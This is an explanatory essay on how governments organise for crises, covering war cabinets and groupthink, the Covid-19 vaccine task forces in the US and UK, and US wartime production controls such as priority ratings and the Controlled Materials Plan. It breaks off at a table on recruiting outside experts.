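The psychologist Irving Janis argued in the early 1970s that close-knit groups can make terrible decisions because their members value agreement too much, a problem he called groupthink. The risk is highest when such a group is isolated, has a forceful leader, and faces great stress with little hope of a better option. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, feel invulnerable, and shield the leader from people who disagree. They consider too few options and ignore warnings. Janis's best-known example was Kennedy's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He thought many of the same people avoided groupthink in ExComm 18 months later.

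A war cabinet meets almost all of these conditions by design, so it matters whether Janis was right. Researchers have found only partial support for his theory. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of historical cases and laboratory tests, was more favorable and concluded that the theory had been useful for generating research. According to Simply Psychology, one analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster found several of the symptoms but not the cohesion that was supposed to cause them.

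Case studies also have a selection problem, because researchers who start from famous disasters will find close-knit groups that failed but miss those that decided well. Laboratory groups avoid this problem, but strangers in an experiment have little in common with ministers who have worked together for years.

One part of the argument holds even without the full theory. Suppose each of five ministers has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently and vote, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them simply follow the leader, the group is right only 70% of the time, and the other four have added nothing. (An independent majority of 23 would be right 98% of the time, so shrinking a cabinet can cost some accuracy. But real ministers read the same briefings, and their errors overlap.)

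Janis's remedies for groupthink are to have the leader speak last, to have someone argue against the favoured option, and to consult outsiders. Simply Psychology calls them "proven", which seems too strong given how little support the theory has. Still, they take only a few minutes per meeting, and a secretary can make them routine by asking each member for a written view before the leader speaks.

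### Setting one up

A prime minister could settle the main design choices in a short note to colleagues:

> Until 30 June, the five ministers named below will decide all questions about the war for the whole government. The Deputy Prime Minister, one of the five, will chair a committee on home affairs and bring us only what it cannot settle. Any minister may attend when we discuss his or her department. The Cabinet Secretary will send out each decision the same evening, with a named owner and a deadline. The full Cabinet will decide on peace terms, conscription and any extension of this arrangement.

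A war cabinet can have more or fewer than five members, but each extra member makes it harder to refuse the next. Whether members should also run ministries depends mainly on how long the crisis will last and how much of the government it involves. The full Cabinet should have a short list of questions, covering decisions that need every minister's support. Lloyd George, for example, called all his ministers together over Ireland and the law that doubled the electorate.

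### Signs of failure

Ministers outside the group may learn about decisions in their own field from the minutes, so a guaranteed right to attend is safer than an invitation. In 1918 the Secretary of State for War was the only person who could dismiss the army's chief of staff, but he was not a member of the War Cabinet. Midleton argued that the minister might have to make that decision after missing the discussions that led to it. Curzon had the impression, but would not swear, that the minister attended whenever the group discussed matters on which he wanted to give an opinion.

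Departments may also fail to carry out what the group decides. Midleton said that departments had been bidding against each other for contracts because their heads no longer met. He had sat on a committee that reported great waste, and as far as he knew nobody had acted on its report. The secretary can check by picking ten decisions from two weeks earlier and asking each department what it has done about them. If several have done nothing, the group should make fewer decisions and follow up more of them.

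The leader can become overloaded again even when the group works well. Midleton complained that every appointment now fell to an overburdened prime minister. Critics in the Second World War thought that Churchill should not also be minister of defence, though the official history considers his partnership with the Chiefs of Staff a success. A simple test is whether business stops when the leader is away. ExComm met without Kennedy on 19 November 1962, according to the CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the NSC* (1962).

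A war cabinet that holds a coalition together can end when the coalition splits. Netanyahu dissolved Israel's war cabinet eight days after Gantz resigned. His spokesman, quoted in L'Orient Today's *Israel official says PM dissolves war cabinet* (2024), said the body had been a "prerequisite" for Gantz to join the government. Far-right ministers had been demanding seats, and BBC's *Israeli PM scraps war cabinet after key departures* (2024) reports that decisions about the war went back to the security cabinet and the full cabinet. Coalition partners can agree at the start who would replace a departing member and which body would decide in the meantime, so that the government does not have to redesign its decision-making in the middle of a war if the coalition splits.

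## Setting up an emergency task force

Even a good war cabinet handles problems more or less one at a time, and a problem that needs daily attention for months can crowd out the rest. A government can give such a problem to a task force, a temporary body with one goal, its own leader and special authority over money and staff. The task force makes most decisions itself, and ministers see only the few that need their approval. Operation Warp Speed in the United States and the Vaccine Taskforce in Britain both began in the spring of 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, and people in both countries were receiving one by that December.

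### Six steps, and what each replaces

1. Set one goal with a number and a date. A ministry normally pursues dozens of aims at once. With a single goal, staff can settle many arguments themselves by asking which option gets there sooner.
2. Make one person accountable for reaching it. Normally several departments each own a part of a problem, and nobody answers for the whole.
3. Give that person direct access to the head of government. This replaces the climb through the layers of a ministry, and it means that someone who outranks both sides can settle a dispute with another department.
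4. Commit money before anyone knows what will work. Treasuries normally release money in stages, as each stage produces evidence. That wastes less, but the stages then have to follow one another.
5. Take staff from every body whose skills or powers the job needs, and have them work as one team. Normally each body drafts in its own office and sends papers to the others for comment.
6. Set an end date. A permanent body can let a hard task slip into next year's plan, whereas a leader who will be gone in six months can't.

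### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal was to have 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer.

The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense ran the operation together. The health department had medical expertise and contacts with drug companies, and the military had engineers and people used to moving large quantities of goods. The operation's two leaders were Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, as chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics officer, as chief operating officer. A chart in GAO (2021) shows four areas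 of work under them: vaccines, therapeutics, supply and distribution, and security.

This technically broke the rule of one accountable leader, but it probably did little harm because choosing vaccines and delivering them are fairly separate jobs. The operation also had no firm end date, since the partnership carried on under another name after the change of president in January 2021.

Warp Speed backed six vaccines that used three technologies. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus.

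| Technology | How it presents the spike protein | Developers | Stage at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Genetic instructions from which the body makes the protein | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorised for emergency use |
| Viral vector | A virus that can't multiply carries the instructions | Janssen; AstraZeneca | Final-phase trials |
| Protein | The finished protein, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK | Final-phase trials; middle-phase trials |

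Vaccine trials have three phases. The first usually tests safety on fewer than 100 healthy people, the second involves up to a few hundred, and the third may involve thousands. Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines combined phases or ran them at the same time, and some carried out animal studies alongside human trials. All of them still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large studies. The two vaccines authorised in December 2020 were about 95% effective in trials that had followed people for about two months after their second dose. The time saved therefore seems to have come more from cutting the gaps between pieces of work than from skipping the work itself.

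Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. A company would normally hesitate to do this, because it loses the money if the vaccine fails. In some cases the government took on that risk. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, t the number of months saved, V the value of having the vaccine a month sooner, and C the cost of early production. Early production is worthwhile when

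p × t × V > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose the vaccine has a 30% chance, early production saves four months, and it costs $500 million. The expected loss is $350 million, so the gamble pays if a month is worth more than about $290 million. A pandemic costs a large economy far more than that. (The formula treats the vaccine as the only one. If another may arrive first, saving four months on this one is worth less.)

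The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The first Americans received an authorised vaccine on 14 December, seven months after the announcement. But by 31 January 2021 companies had released only 63.7 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million, and GAO found that the operation had not yet met its production goal.

Manufacturing was the new bottleneck. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. Officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move an order to the front of a supplier's queue. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 military staff to check quality at two plants until the plants could hire their own. A drug company could not have made any of these decisions, and an ordinary ministry might have taken weeks over each.

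### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's business department set up the Vaccine Taskforce in early April 2020, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had proposed it because he wanted a dedicated team outside the health department. The officials on the first team knew little about the drug industry, and they had handed the survey of possible vaccines to a management consultancy that had no specialist knowledge of vaccines either.

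In May Boris Johnson asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invests in new drug companies, to take over. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2025) lists her conditions: a clear mandate, reporting directly to the Prime Minister; a place in the business department with quick decisions; a dedicated budget; a six-month term; and the final word on communications. She was unpaid and gave up two outside roles after checks for conflicts of interest.

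She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she asked for the direct line to Johnson because she wanted authority. She hardly used it, sending him only occasional messages, and spoke to the business secretary, Alok Sharma, most weekends. The line may still have been valuable because officials in other departments knew she could go over their heads.

As in Warp Speed, a second person ran the administrative side. Nick Elliott, who came from the military and defence procurement, became director general and dealt with Whitehall, while Bingham recruited the industry experts. They led a steering group of 11. Each member had one clear task and could build a team for it. The group met for two hours on three mornings a week. By the end of 2020, more than 150 people worked for the task force.

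The approval route for a vaccine contract had five stages:

1. Industry experts under Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, shortlisted the best of about 190 vaccines in development around the world.
2. The team outlined a deal with the company, and a specialist negotiator turned it into a contract.
3. While she negotiated, Elliott's staff wrote the business case, often more than 100 pages long.
4. The business department's top official approved it as accounting officer.
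5. Four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, met at short notice and decided.

Bingham and Elliott attended the last meeting to answer questions, but only ministers could commit public money. Approval was faster because all four ministers met together. Suppose each department needs five days to clear a contract. Clearing it in turn takes 20 days, but if the ministers read it at the same time and meet on the fifth day, it takes five. The same method would work for most decisions that several departments must approve, with or without a task force.

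Bingham thinks this route was efficient and robust, but she was less happy with the paperwork because the standard business case has no section on science. In early June 2020 the task force estimated that it would need about £5 billion up to the end of 2022, and the Treasury did not endorse the budget until September. Bingham says the delay did no harm because the task force could negotiate in the meantime and needed formal consent only for binding contracts. The same delay would have harmed a programme that had to sign contracts in June.

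Britain was also a small customer. About 30 million people were in at-risk groups and most vaccines needed two doses, so it wanted roughly 60 million doses of a vaccine, fewer than the United States, Japan or the European Union. The task force therefore tried to attract companies by helping them run trials and expand production. It stayed out of the EU's joint purchasing scheme, which would have required it to drop its own negotiations and given it no say in which vaccines to buy.

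Other parts of government kept taking up the task force's time. The Cabinet Office wanted a spreadsheet of progress twice a week and invited senior members to meetings about the vaccine roll-out, which they were not responsible for. The National Audit Office proposed to start an audit in July 2020 and agreed to wait only until August. Bingham says that its requests over the next five months obstructed the work at a crucial time. She is not a neutral judge of her own auditors, and a programme that spends billions on products that may fail needs scrutiny. Agreeing at the start what the auditors would ask for, and when, would have taken less time.

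Johnson had given Bingham three goals: to secure vaccines for Britain, to help distribute them fairly around the world, and to prepare the country for future pandemics. The task force did worst on the third, which was the hardest to measure. An official briefing of 16 April 2020, shown to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, warned that Britain lacked the capacity to manufacture enough vaccine, and sought £70–93 million to speed up a new manufacturing centre. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cite evidence from Dix that the centre failed, as did an attempt to get GSK to make Covid-19 vaccines in Britain. A team in a hurry will tend to put off work on a factory for the next pandemic because it has no obvious deadline.

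### The arithmetic of backing several candidates

Suppose a government backs six vaccines, each with a 30% chance of working, and the outcome of one says nothing about the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

A seventh candidate adds only about 3.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but it may still be worth buying. Officials at the Vaccine Taskforce estimated that vaccines that ended the pandemic would be worth between £10 billion and £200 billion to the British economy. At those values, 3.5 points are worth between £350 million and £7 billion. Bingham thought the official calculation was unfit for purpose because every input was a guess. But even this wide range is useful here, because a seventh candidate that costs £200 million is worth buying at either end of the range.

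The 30% figure is only an illustration. In April 2020, experts told Bingham that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of success, and one not yet in trials had 10% or less. With six candidates, each with an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success is 62%. Reaching 88% would take 13 candidates.

This calculation assumes that the vaccines fail independently, which is its weak point. All six Warp Speed vaccines used the spike protein, so all six would have failed if immunity to that protein had not protected people. Vaccines that use the same technology can also share a flaw. The table keeps each candidate's chance of success at 30% and changes only how the failures are linked.

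| How the failures are linked | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Six independent candidates | 88% |
| Three technologies with two candidates each, where each technology has a 50% chance of failing | 80% |
| One shared problem with a 20% chance of stopping all six | 75% |
| Six candidates on one technology that has a 50% chance of failing | 50% |

The third row is based on an 80% chance that the shared problem does not arise. If it does not arise, each candidate must have a 37.5% chance of success to keep its overall chance at 30%. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁶), or 75%. The last row shows why both governments spread their money over several technologies. With a single technology, even a hundred candidates could not raise the chance above 50%.

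Shared causes also make it more likely that many candidates succeed together. Within about a year of its first case, Britain had authorised three of the six vaccines, from Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Moderna. If each of the six had had an independent 15% chance of success, the probability of three or more succeeding would have been about 5%. Probably the experts were too pessimistic and the successes were also linked, perhaps because the spike protein turned out to be a good target.

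A task force can look for shared causes of failure by listing the single events that would stop each candidate. Any event that appears on several lists is a shared cause, and it may have nothing to do with science. Warp Speed officials listed the critical supplies that all six vaccines needed, because a shortage of any of them could have delayed the whole portfolio.

### How much the task forces added

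The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's fourth report, published on 16 April 2026, was largely favourable. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett, the inquiry's chair, called the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic and praised the "excellent work" of the temporary task forces. She wants future governments to again set up specialist task forces quickly and fund a wide range of candidates, knowing that some will fail. She also recommends a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the UK's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and treatments.

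But the task forces are only one of the causes she lists. The others include decades of research on mRNA and other vaccine technologies, Britain's clinical research system, existing networks of scientists, and a regulator willing to work in new ways. Starmer (2026), responding as prime minister, credited the life sciences industry, the health service and its staff. A vaccine would almost certainly have arrived without either task force. Companies had started the first clinical trials by the end of March 2020, about six weeks before Warp Speed began, and Pfizer took a large advance order from the US government but paid for its own share of the development.

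People outside the task forces were also responsible for some of the speed. The British regulator dealt directly with the companies, and the Vaccine Taskforce was not involved in those talks. A minister licensed the Pfizer vaccine on the regulator's recommendation on 2 December 2020, counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and Britain began vaccinating before any other European country.

The task forces could bring doses forward by paying for early production, clearing supply problems and signing contracts quickly. Nobody can say by how many weeks, because there was no comparable programme without a task force. Hallett cites a study which estimated that vaccines had saved about 475,000 lives in England and Scotland by March 2023. Spread evenly over some 120 weeks, that is about 4,000 lives a week. This is only an order of magnitude, because the effect of a week's delay would depend on how many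 people were catching the virus and how many doses were available at the time. It still suggests that a task force which brought doses forward by two or three weeks would have been well worth the effort.

The favourable conditions deserve as much attention as the task force's design. Scientists had already done much of the hardest research, capable companies wanted to do the work, and everyone agreed on what success would look like. A task force would have a much harder job if nobody knew how to make the product or no company wanted to sell it.

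Both task forces also started late relative to the spread of the disease. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, reports more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths worldwide before the first emergency authorisation of a vaccine. Until then, governments needed other ways to contain the virus, and Britain's main one was testing and tracing.

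### NHS Test and Trace

NHS Test and Trace took charge of testing and contact tracing in England at the end of May 2020. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, it had a leader from business, Dido Harding, and a great deal of money, but its reputation was much worse.

The Inquiry's later report on testing is mixed. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, Hallett found that the expanded system was "extremely effective" once it existed. The early efforts suffered from poor planning, ignorance of what public and private laboratories could already do, and a failure to work with those laboratories and with local authorities experienced in contact tracing. Some of the worst damage happened before Test and Trace began, so it would be unfair to blame the new body for it. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but officials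 gave up community testing and tracing in March for lack of capacity.

The problem was also of a different type. A vaccine programme needs one success out of several attempts. A tracing programme has to find the infected person, reach the contacts, reach them in time, and persuade them to stay at home, and if any link fails the infection can spread. Suppose each of the four links works 80% of the time. The whole chain then works in

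0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of cases. If the task force spends a fortune on making the first link perfect, the figure rises only to 51%. The other links depend on council staff who know the area, and on employers and families, and a central task force has little authority over any of them.

When an epidemic is growing exponentially, a late start does more harm to a task force that is expanding testing. If cases double every week, doubling testing capacity only keeps up with one week of growth. Starting a vaccine task force in May, by contrast, does not make its portfolio of vaccines less likely to work.

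A single goal can also lead a team to overlook harm outside its own work. In one week of what the press called the "pingdemic", when the contact-tracing app told large numbers of people to isolate, about 4.5 million people were isolating, or 7% of British adults. The Inquiry found that this directly affected the economy. Such a week looks like a success if a tracing service is judged by how many contacts it notifies, so someone outside the service has to weigh the harm.

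### The programme for treatments

Britain's programme for Covid-19 treatments, which included an Antivirals Taskforce, is a closer comparison because it also had to find and buy medical products. In closing submissions to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, counsel for a participating group called it slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results than the vaccine programme. People with weak immune systems, whom vaccines protected less well, were left behind. Counsel said this was because the vaccine programme had received "the highest possible priority, independence and funding".

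This is an advocate's argument, and Hallett was more positive. She counts the therapeutics task forces among the things that worked, and credits dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory drug, with saving 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. But doctors already knew the drug well, and it was RECOVERY, a large clinical trial, that identified it as a treatment for Covid-19. The antivirals task force evidently still had to apply for its budget, since the Treasury's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry covers a separate business case for antivirals, followed by a bid for more money and for approval to buy.

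If counsel is right, the vaccine programme succeeded partly because officials always dealt with it first, which they can do for only one programme. A prime minister can probably support several leaders who call as rarely as Bingham did. But if ten programmes all have top priority, their contracts will again wait for the same four ministers. A government should rank its task forces when it creates them, so that officials know whose contract to handle first.

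### Which problems suit a task force

An emergency task force is most suitable when the government can state the goal as a number, when one success out of several attempts is enough, and when spending more can get results sooner. It also helps if existing services can deliver the resulting product. The Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines, and the health service, which already vaccinated millions of people against flu every winter, gave the injections.

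An emergency task force is poorly suited to work that runs through hundreds of local bodies. The Inquiry's criticism of the early tracing effort suggests that it is usually better to give those bodies money and common standards and keep the centre small. Because a task force has a single goal, it is also unsuited to decisions that trade one public good against another, such as whether to close schools.

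A task force's capacity will last only if a permanent body is responsible for it. The Vaccine Taskforce reached this conclusion about its own work and called for a permanent system for developing, making and supplying vaccines, in a report that is now evidence in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Some of the taskforce's expertise moved to the UK Health Security Agency (2025), which also took in staff from Test and Trace.

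A government can check quite early whether a task force is working. Its leader should be able to name the last dispute that the head of government, or someone acting for him, settled in her favour, and how long it took. If she can't, she may not have the direct access described in her letter of appointment. Staff who spend their mornings writing progress reports for other departments need protection from these demands. The government can also check whether the task force has built anything that already existed elsewhere. A national testing programme, for example, could have started with a few days of calling every laboratory in the country.

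## Mobilising the whole administration for war

A task force can go to the front of every queue only while few other programmes can do the same. In a major war, hundreds of programmes are urgent, and they need the same steel, ships and workers. Administrative mobilisation means redirecting and enlarging the whole state administration for such an effort, and someone then has to rank goals that are all important. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the official history that the US Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, gives the example of deciding whether the next 100,000 men should build aircraft, join the infantry or grow food for allies.

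The United States went through six main agencies in under four years before one of them could make its rulings stick. (The Bureau had helped to design several of them, so its history is not neutral, but it is frank about what went wrong.)

### Six agencies in four years

| Agency | Created | What it could do | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | Survey resources and suggest a plan | The president disliked its plan for an all-powerful agency and dissolved it in November |
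| Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Advise, through seven members with no chairman | It had no authority of its own |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Set priorities for some materials | It had rivals of equal rank and little control over civilian production |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Divide materials between military, civilian and foreign uses | Departments appealed to the president against its decisions |
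| War Production Board | January 1942 | Use all the president's powers over industry, through one chairman | The armed services still signed the contracts and fought its rulings |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Settle disputes between agencies for the president | It was the last of the series |

Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, blames the early failures mainly on President Franklin Roosevelt, who gave none of these bodies clear authority. Roosevelt saw no need for a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat", as Landon-Lane and Rockoff recount in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). One result was that Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, gave orders to the office run by William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, while Knudsen sat on the board that employed Nelson.

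The Bureau defends the slow start, arguing that the highly centralised direction some people wanted in 1940 was neither essential nor possible until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. That is plausible for a divided country at peace, but it can't explain the 17 months between the attack and the creation of the Office of War Mobilization.

Nelson became chairman of the War Production Board and almost immediately left contracting to the Army and Navy. He told a Senate committee that he could not have recruited suitable people to handle contracting, and he thought taking it over would slow production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect he had little choice, because he had no staff who could evaluate so many contracts. But he had given up his best means of limiting what the services ordered.

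He also could not rank the services' programmes himself, because dividing metal between aircraft and tanks would have meant deciding what kind of war to fight, which was a matter for the president and the military chiefs. Civilian agencies brought pressure on him through Congress and the press, and the Bureau described him as the "much-abused referee of a free-for-all fight".

The eventual solution began with a small office for a different problem, disputes between agencies over prices and wages. Roosevelt appointed James Byrnes to settle these in October 1942. Byrnes worked rather like an appeal court, hearing only disputes that the agencies had failed to settle, so he could manage with a handful of assistants. He had no production programme of his own to defend, and his room in the White House reminded everyone that the president supported him. Agencies soon brought him other disputes,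 and in May 1943 he became Director of War Mobilization, popularly known as the "Assistant President". That month a Senate subcommittee had pointed out the drawback of his first office, which resolved problems but did not prevent them.

### When the weapons arrived

The next table uses figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff collected. Output is in billions of dollars at 1943 costs.

| Year | Munitions output | Workers in the munitions industry in September |
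|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 4.4 million |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 6.1 million |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 8.4 million |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 10.2 million |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 9.3 million |

Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months of Pearl Harbor, and the armed services placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. Monthly output peaked around the end of 1943, about 18 months after those contracts were placed, because firms first had to build factories and train workers.

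The administration also needed time to grow. *Defensive War*, another part of the Bureau's history, dates the rules that let war agencies hire quickly to March 1942, two months after the War Production Board opened. Output nearly quadrupled that year, while the Board was still looking for a workable way to control it.

### How every order became urgent

The first method of control was a rating on each order. From the summer of 1940, a factory with two orders had to fill the one with the higher rating first. By March 1941 there were three letters, A, B and C, each with ten grades. The system broke down in stages:

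1. Officials tended to give the top rating, A-1, to every contract that crossed their desks. Nobody could then blame them if one was late.
2. Contractors passed their rating on to suppliers, and could attach it to any material they thought the job needed.
3. So many orders carried an A-1 rating that it no longer told a factory what to make first. Officials split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j.
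4. The new top grades filled up too, so officials added AA and later AAA above them.
5. Factories that had more top-rated orders than they could fill took them by date. The Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent.

A priority rating cost nothing to issue, never expired and was not tied to any quantity of metal. Officials could therefore hand out far more claims than there were goods, a problem known as priority inflation. People called a rating a "hunting license" because it did not guarantee the holder any metal.

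Ratings also created a great deal of work. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week. If each took an official 20 minutes, handling them all would have required about 900 people working 48 hours a week.

The military programmes were too large in total for better ratings to solve the problem. According to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau's history, the programmes for 1942 added up to about $60 billion in January, when the War Production Board thought the economy could produce about $40 billion. The economy ended up producing about 10% more than the Board thought it could. After hard arguments, the Army halved its programme for the year, from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November.

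Reviewers who questioned individual requests found plenty to cut. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the country urgently needed escort ships. Estimates made in good faith could be just as inaccurate. The Army and Navy Munitions Board had estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but Gropman gives the real figure as nearly a million.

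### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board first tried to replace ratings by deciding centrally how much material each plant could have. Under the Production Requirements Plan, which became compulsory during 1942, manufacturers reported their orders, stocks and needs, and the Board then authorised what each could buy. The Bureau's history gives the plan's coverage as about 30,000 plants in one place and 10,000 large contractors in another. The Board had too few staff to handle either number. Critics pointed out that losing one company's form might stop production of a vital bombsight part. The reports did, however, reveal large unused stocks.

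Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan. He drew partly on Britain's system for allocating steel, which an American committee had just studied, and he had British advisers flown over to help. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. Most war production needed at least one of these, so limiting them would limit almost everything else. It worked as follows:

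1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the office for civilian supplies, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The Board checked the estimates and compared the total with the expected supply.
3. A committee divided the supply among the claimants for the next quarter.
4. Each claimant cut its programmes to fit its share, then divided the share among its main contractors.
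5. Contractors passed parts of their shares to subcontractors, with a number that worked like a ration ticket.
6. Mills filled orders that carried these numbers and reported what they had shipped.

Manufacturers of common goods that many firms bought could get their metal directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Suppose a mill can ship 100 tonnes of steel next quarter. The Navy's contractors have ordered 70 tonnes, the Army's contractors 50 and farm machinery makers 30, all in one-tonne orders. Under the rating system, officials rate all 150 orders A-1. The Navy's orders arrived first, so its contractors get 70 tonnes, including 20 for ships that nobody will start building until next year. The Army's contractors get 30 tonnes and the farm machinery makers get none. The Army then persuades officials to raise its 50 orders to AA. A week later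 the Navy does the same for its 70 orders. Officials have now made 270 rulings, and the steel is divided as it was after the first 150.

Under the Controlled Materials Plan, the committee receives requests for 150 tonnes but has only 100 to allot. It rejects the 20 tonnes requested for next year's ships, then makes three allocations: 40 tonnes to the Navy, 40 to the Army and 20 to farm machinery. The Navy decides which ships to delay because it knows them better than the committee does.

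With 12 claimants and three metals, the real committee had to settle about 36 figures a quarter. At the June 1942 rate, applications for ratings would have come to about 1.7 million a quarter. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because agencies and contractors now made many of the detailed decisions and orders for parts still carried ratings. But the decisions that reached the top were few enough for a committee to consider.

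In the last quarter of 1943, claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, when only 15.4 million were expected to be available. The Board allotted 16.7 million, slightly more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure. Claimants still had a reason to exaggerate their needs, and the office that allocated aluminium for aircraft seems to have kept two sets of books for a while.

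### What the plan did not control

A shipyard that had all its steel could still lack valves. The Board had already had to schedule the production of some scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, before the winter of 1942–43. In February 1943 it set common rules for this scheduling, which Charles Wilson of General Electric oversaw, and extended it to more parts. Wilson and Eberstadt both needed the same industry divisions of the Board. Nelson told them to consult each other, but this did not work. He then put several divisions under Wilson and, less than two weeks later, asked Eberstadt to resign, months before Eberstadt's own plan took effect. In February 1944 the Board simplified the most detailed version of the parts scheme because the paperwork had become unworkable.

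The government had less control over workers than over metal. The War Manpower Commission, created in April 1942, could not draft, assign or punish civilian workers. A year later its chairman gained the power to stop employers from hiring people at higher pay than in their last job, unless the move helped the war effort. The Controlled Materials Plan also limited demand for labour, since a factory with less steel needed fewer workers.

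### Whether wartime administration was efficient

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the surge in American weapons production. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 account was the most influential, noted that output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, but recruiting and training people to run it took months, and it became compulsory only in July 1943. By then, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in December 1943, and their tests found no change in between. Copper production had peaked in June 1943, and claimants did not pass on all the metal they received, so the worst shortages were probably over.

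The mobilisation has been compared to a gold rush. The government offered generous prices and took on much of the risk, and companies and workers hurried to where the money was. The aluminium company Alcoa, for example, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered it good profits at little risk.

The timing is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge. It is weaker evidence on whether the country made the right mix of weapons, because an index of total output rises with each extra tank even if there is no ship to carry it. The services had also begun cutting and balancing their programmes in autumn 1942, before the plan took effect, so ranking the programmes may have helped even if rationing the metal did not.

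Landon-Lane and Rockoff also describe the plan as a retreat from central control, because it left agencies and contractors to make decisions that the Board had tried to make itself. The Board gave up a huge number of decisions with no sign that output suffered, which may be the most useful finding for a government short of decision-makers.

Gropman rejects the idea that American war production was a miracle. The United States had plentiful raw materials, skilled workers, two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers, and some five million unemployed people at the end of 1941. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* puts war production at 2% of total output in 1939, 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943, and attributes most of the increase to growth from idle capacity and to lower civilian investment. A country already using all its workers and factories would have to divert them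 from other work from the start, so it would need a working system for ranking programmes much sooner.

The government also wasted a lot. It paid for factories that it could not supply with workers or materials, and locomotive works switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. The Bureau doubts that anyone could easily have prevented this without slowing production, because officials did not yet have data on how much material each weapon used. Moving fast probably made some waste unavoidable, but it did not require four years of reorganisation. Gropman thinks that better organisation might have shortened the war.

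The agency in charge of defence production during the Korean War repeated the earlier mistake with ratings. According to Time, it began with a tangle of stopgap priorities and then had to bring back the Controlled Materials Plan.

### Using the method in another emergency

The same approach can work for anything scarce that many departments need, such as generators, engineers or intensive-care nurses. A government could begin by adding up all the requests. If they far exceed the supply, ministers should cut or postpone whole programmes before anyone ranks individual orders. The government can then allot the few scarcest resources to departments for a fixed period and let each department divide its share. Disputes should go to someone who runs no programme and whose rulings the head of government will support.

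The clearest warning sign is that most requests have the top rating. The ratings then no longer show which requests should come first, and adding a higher grade will help only briefly. Officials should also track how much of each allotment goes unused. A large unused share means either that departments are exaggerating their needs or that the shortage has ended and it may be time to drop the controls. If department heads keep persuading the head of government to reverse rulings, the person who settles disputes does not have enough authority, and more disputes will end up back with the head of government.

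## Bringing outside experts into government quickly

Donald Nelson's difficulty in finding people to handle war contracts is common in emergencies. A government may have the authority and money to act, but the people who understand the problem work for universities or companies. It can get their help in several ways, some much faster than others.

| Route | How it works | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
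| Secondment | An employer lends someone for a fixed period | The employer's consent and conflict-of-interest checks |
| Direct hiring authority | An agency hires people with scarce skills without the usual ranking of applicants | Permission to use the authority, then vetting |
| Unpaid or token-paid service | The expert works for nothing or for a nominal sum | Checks on outside income and shares |
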